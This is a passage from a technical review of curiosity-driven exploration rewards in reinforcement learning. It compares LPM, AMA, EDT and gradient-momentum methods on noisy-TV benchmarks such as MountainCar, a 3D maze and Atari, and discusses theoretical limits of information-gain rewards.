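In the proof, the assumption makes c·r equal to the log-likelihood of θ_D minus the average log-likelihood under the earlier beliefs. The first term is at least the average under the later beliefs, and by Jensen's inequality the second is at most log p(D). The difference is therefore at least the average log-likelihood under the later beliefs minus log p(D), and this lower bound equals the information gain. By the theorem, zero gain also implies zero reward, and the converse holds if the likelihood varies with the error.

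Hou and colleagues call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the inequality is weaker than that. A small reward guarantees a small gain, but when the reward is large, the gain could be large or small.

The idealised reward also differs from the one the agent receives. It averages over many possible parameter settings, whereas the error model learns from errors made by recent versions of one network. The idealised reward measures both errors on D itself and can never be negative, but LPM uses new outcomes and can give negative rewards. The analysis also assumes Gaussian noise of the same size everywhere, which is not true of a noisy TV. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis is difficult without the Gaussian assumption, and rely on experiments for those cases.

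A second theorem is meant to show that the average over parameters is necessary, because the reward computed from a single earlier setting could be negative even when the information gain is positive. The proof needs a setting that fits D better than θ_D, but none exists if θ_D is the best fit, as Hou and colleagues intend it to be in practice. Averaging may still be useful because it makes the reward less random.

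Even an exact measure of information gain can be a poor guide to exploration. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that may or may not ring one day. At the start, the agent chooses between finding out whether the alarm will ever ring and keeping a display of random digits and colours running. Rewards for surprise favour the display, even though the agent knows the rule behind it and could still simulate it after inspecting the alarm. If the agent chooses the display, it cannot learn in any finite time whether a silent alarm will ever ring.

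Viteri and colleagues also found that, under some versions of information gain, the policy that earns the most reward collects less evidence than another policy could. Total information gain without discounting avoids this if there are finitely many possible worlds, each with a positive prior probability. Hou and colleagues' agents used a discount factor of 0.99 in the maze and Atari experiments, so this guarantee would not cover them even if LPM measured information gain exactly.

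### LPM and AMA with and without noise

Hou and colleagues first tested LPM on noisy MNIST, which Mavor-Parker and colleagues had used to test AMA. LPM's rewards for copied and random pairs were similar from the start, and both fell to about zero after 150 training steps. AMA took about 400 steps to settle, and until then an agent using it would have preferred the random pairs. However, an agent whose curiosity reward was zero for everything would also pass this test.

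The next test was a three-dimensional maze with three rooms and 2,176 states. Hou and colleagues ran each method with ten random seeds and counted the states it visited. One noisy version had a wall of flickering pixels in the middle room, and another showed a random photograph whenever the agent chose to do nothing. LPM visited the most states in both, 1,434 with the wall and 1,340 with the photographs.

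Without noise, EDT did best, reaching 1,276 states. It rewards states that are far in time from those already visited in the episode. LPM averaged 1,347.6 states over all three versions, which implies about 1,269 without noise. LPM thus visited more states with noise than without, so differences of this size may be partly chance.

Hou and colleagues give the clearest figures for AMA in MountainCar, a task in which the agent sees a car's position and speed and controls its acceleration. They divided the possible states into 100 bins and counted how many the agent visited. In the noisy version the agent had a second control, and setting it above zero froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers. The table gives averages and standard deviations over five runs:

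| Method | Coverage without noise (%) | Coverage with noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5 ± 9.1 | 67.0 ± 14.6 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 ± 2.0 | 61.0 ± 5.0 |
| EDT | 82.2 ± 13.6 | 53.5 ± 10.5 |
| EME (another reward for distance between states) | 89.2 ± 3.4 | 32.5 ± 11.3 |
| Random network distillation | 45.5 ± 14.5 | 28.0 ± 10.1 |
| AMA | 33.0 ± 12.3 | 13.2 ± 4.6 |
| Curiosity about inverse dynamics features | 90.9 ± 5.1 | 12.8 ± 3.2 |

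AMA had the lowest coverage without noise, and noise then reduced it by 60%. Without noise, nearly all of the variance that AMA subtracts should be the model's own error, so the low score is consistent with absorbed error having removed the agent's curiosity. But random network distillation also did poorly, and it subtracts no variance. An agent with AMA's network and the plain prediction error as its reward would isolate the effect of the subtraction, but the table doesn't include one. In the original experiments, AMA's results depended on its two settings, so different tuning might have helped.

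LPM lost only 12% of its coverage when noise was added, but it ranked fifth of the seven methods without noise. Its lead over ensemble disagreement with noise was small compared with the variation between runs.

In three Atari games, each tested with and without noise, LPM had the highest score in four of the six cases. When idle actions produced random photographs, its score fell by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in UpNDown, and rose by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. EME scored highest in ordinary Space Invaders, but its score fell to zero with noise. In a MiniGrid task where the agent had to avoid lava, LPM did about as well as plain curiosity about inverse dynamics features.

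### When learning stalls

Learning progress is zero both when a model has fully learned a TV and when it has stopped learning a region too early. Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026), in *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, object to rewards based on changes in loss for this reason. Loss can plateau before it drops abruptly, and it can rise temporarily before it falls. The reward would be zero on the plateau and negative during the rise. They argue that LPM estimates the change in error better than earlier methods but still measures only that change.

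In a later review, Schmidhuber says that babies and scientists lose interest in things "predicted to remain unpredictable despite some effort", which saves time only if those things do remain unpredictable.

LPM avoids one cause of stalled learning because its world model does not train with the Gaussian NLL. If that model were replaced with an NLL-trained network like the one that failed to learn Seitzer and colleagues' sine curve, the squared error would stay at 0.0801 where the prediction stays flat, so LPM's reward there would be zero. Elsewhere, as the network went from half the wave's height to a perfect fit, the error would fall from 0.0201 to 0.0001 and the rewards would add up to log 201, or about 5.3. The reward would draw the agent to data that already have most of the weight in training, and the flat part would get neither visits nor weight.

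A designer who needs a variance for planning can still train the mean with the squared error, as in Stirn and colleagues' faithful method, and have the agent compute its progress from the mean alone. The NLL's weighting then can't make the reward disappear, but the reward would still disappear if the network were too small or too strongly regularised to learn more.

Slow learning is also hard to detect. In the half-trained corridor, individual squared errors are either 1 or 49, with a standard deviation of 24. If an update lowers the average from 25.0 to 24.9, the agent would need about 115,000 readings before the update and as many after it just to reduce the sampling error to the size of the improvement. Averaging over the pixels of an image helps to the extent that their errors are independent.

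### Using the direction of the errors

Blad and colleagues propose measuring changes in the model's parameters instead of its loss, an idea that Schmidhuber had mentioned in 1991. Their method compares each observation's gradient with momentum, a running average of earlier gradients. Apart from a constant factor, the reward is

Σ |gᵢmᵢ/sᵢ|

where gᵢ is the observation's gradient for parameter i, mᵢ is the momentum and sᵢ adjusts for the parameter's usual scale.

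For a single prediction trained with the squared error, and without the scaling, the gradient is the signed error. In the half-trained corridor, its size is 1 or 7, always in the same direction, so the momentum settles at 4. The average reward is (1 × 4 + 7 × 4)/2 = 16, which equals b². This reward is positive even if the loss is not falling. At the TV, the errors are +5 and −5, so the momentum averages out to zero and the reward is close to zero.

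Blad and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier that could choose its training data from four groups, with label noise ranging from 0% to 75%. An agent rewarded for prediction error chose mostly the noisiest data. One using the new reward divided its training almost evenly among the groups, so it did not avoid the noise. In another test, all the labels were learnable but some were harder to learn. The agent chose the groups that improved quickly first and the slower ones later, but the classifier learned no faster overall than with random choice. In four MiniGrid tasks, the new reward recovered exploration that agents with plain curiosity had lost when observations were unpredictable.

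The sine curve would be difficult for this reward too, because the momentum is small where the gradients from the tops and bottoms of the waves cancel, as it is for noise. Blad and colleagues acknowledge that weakly aligned gradients can be confused with noise, and their method postpones such data until the network has developed better features.
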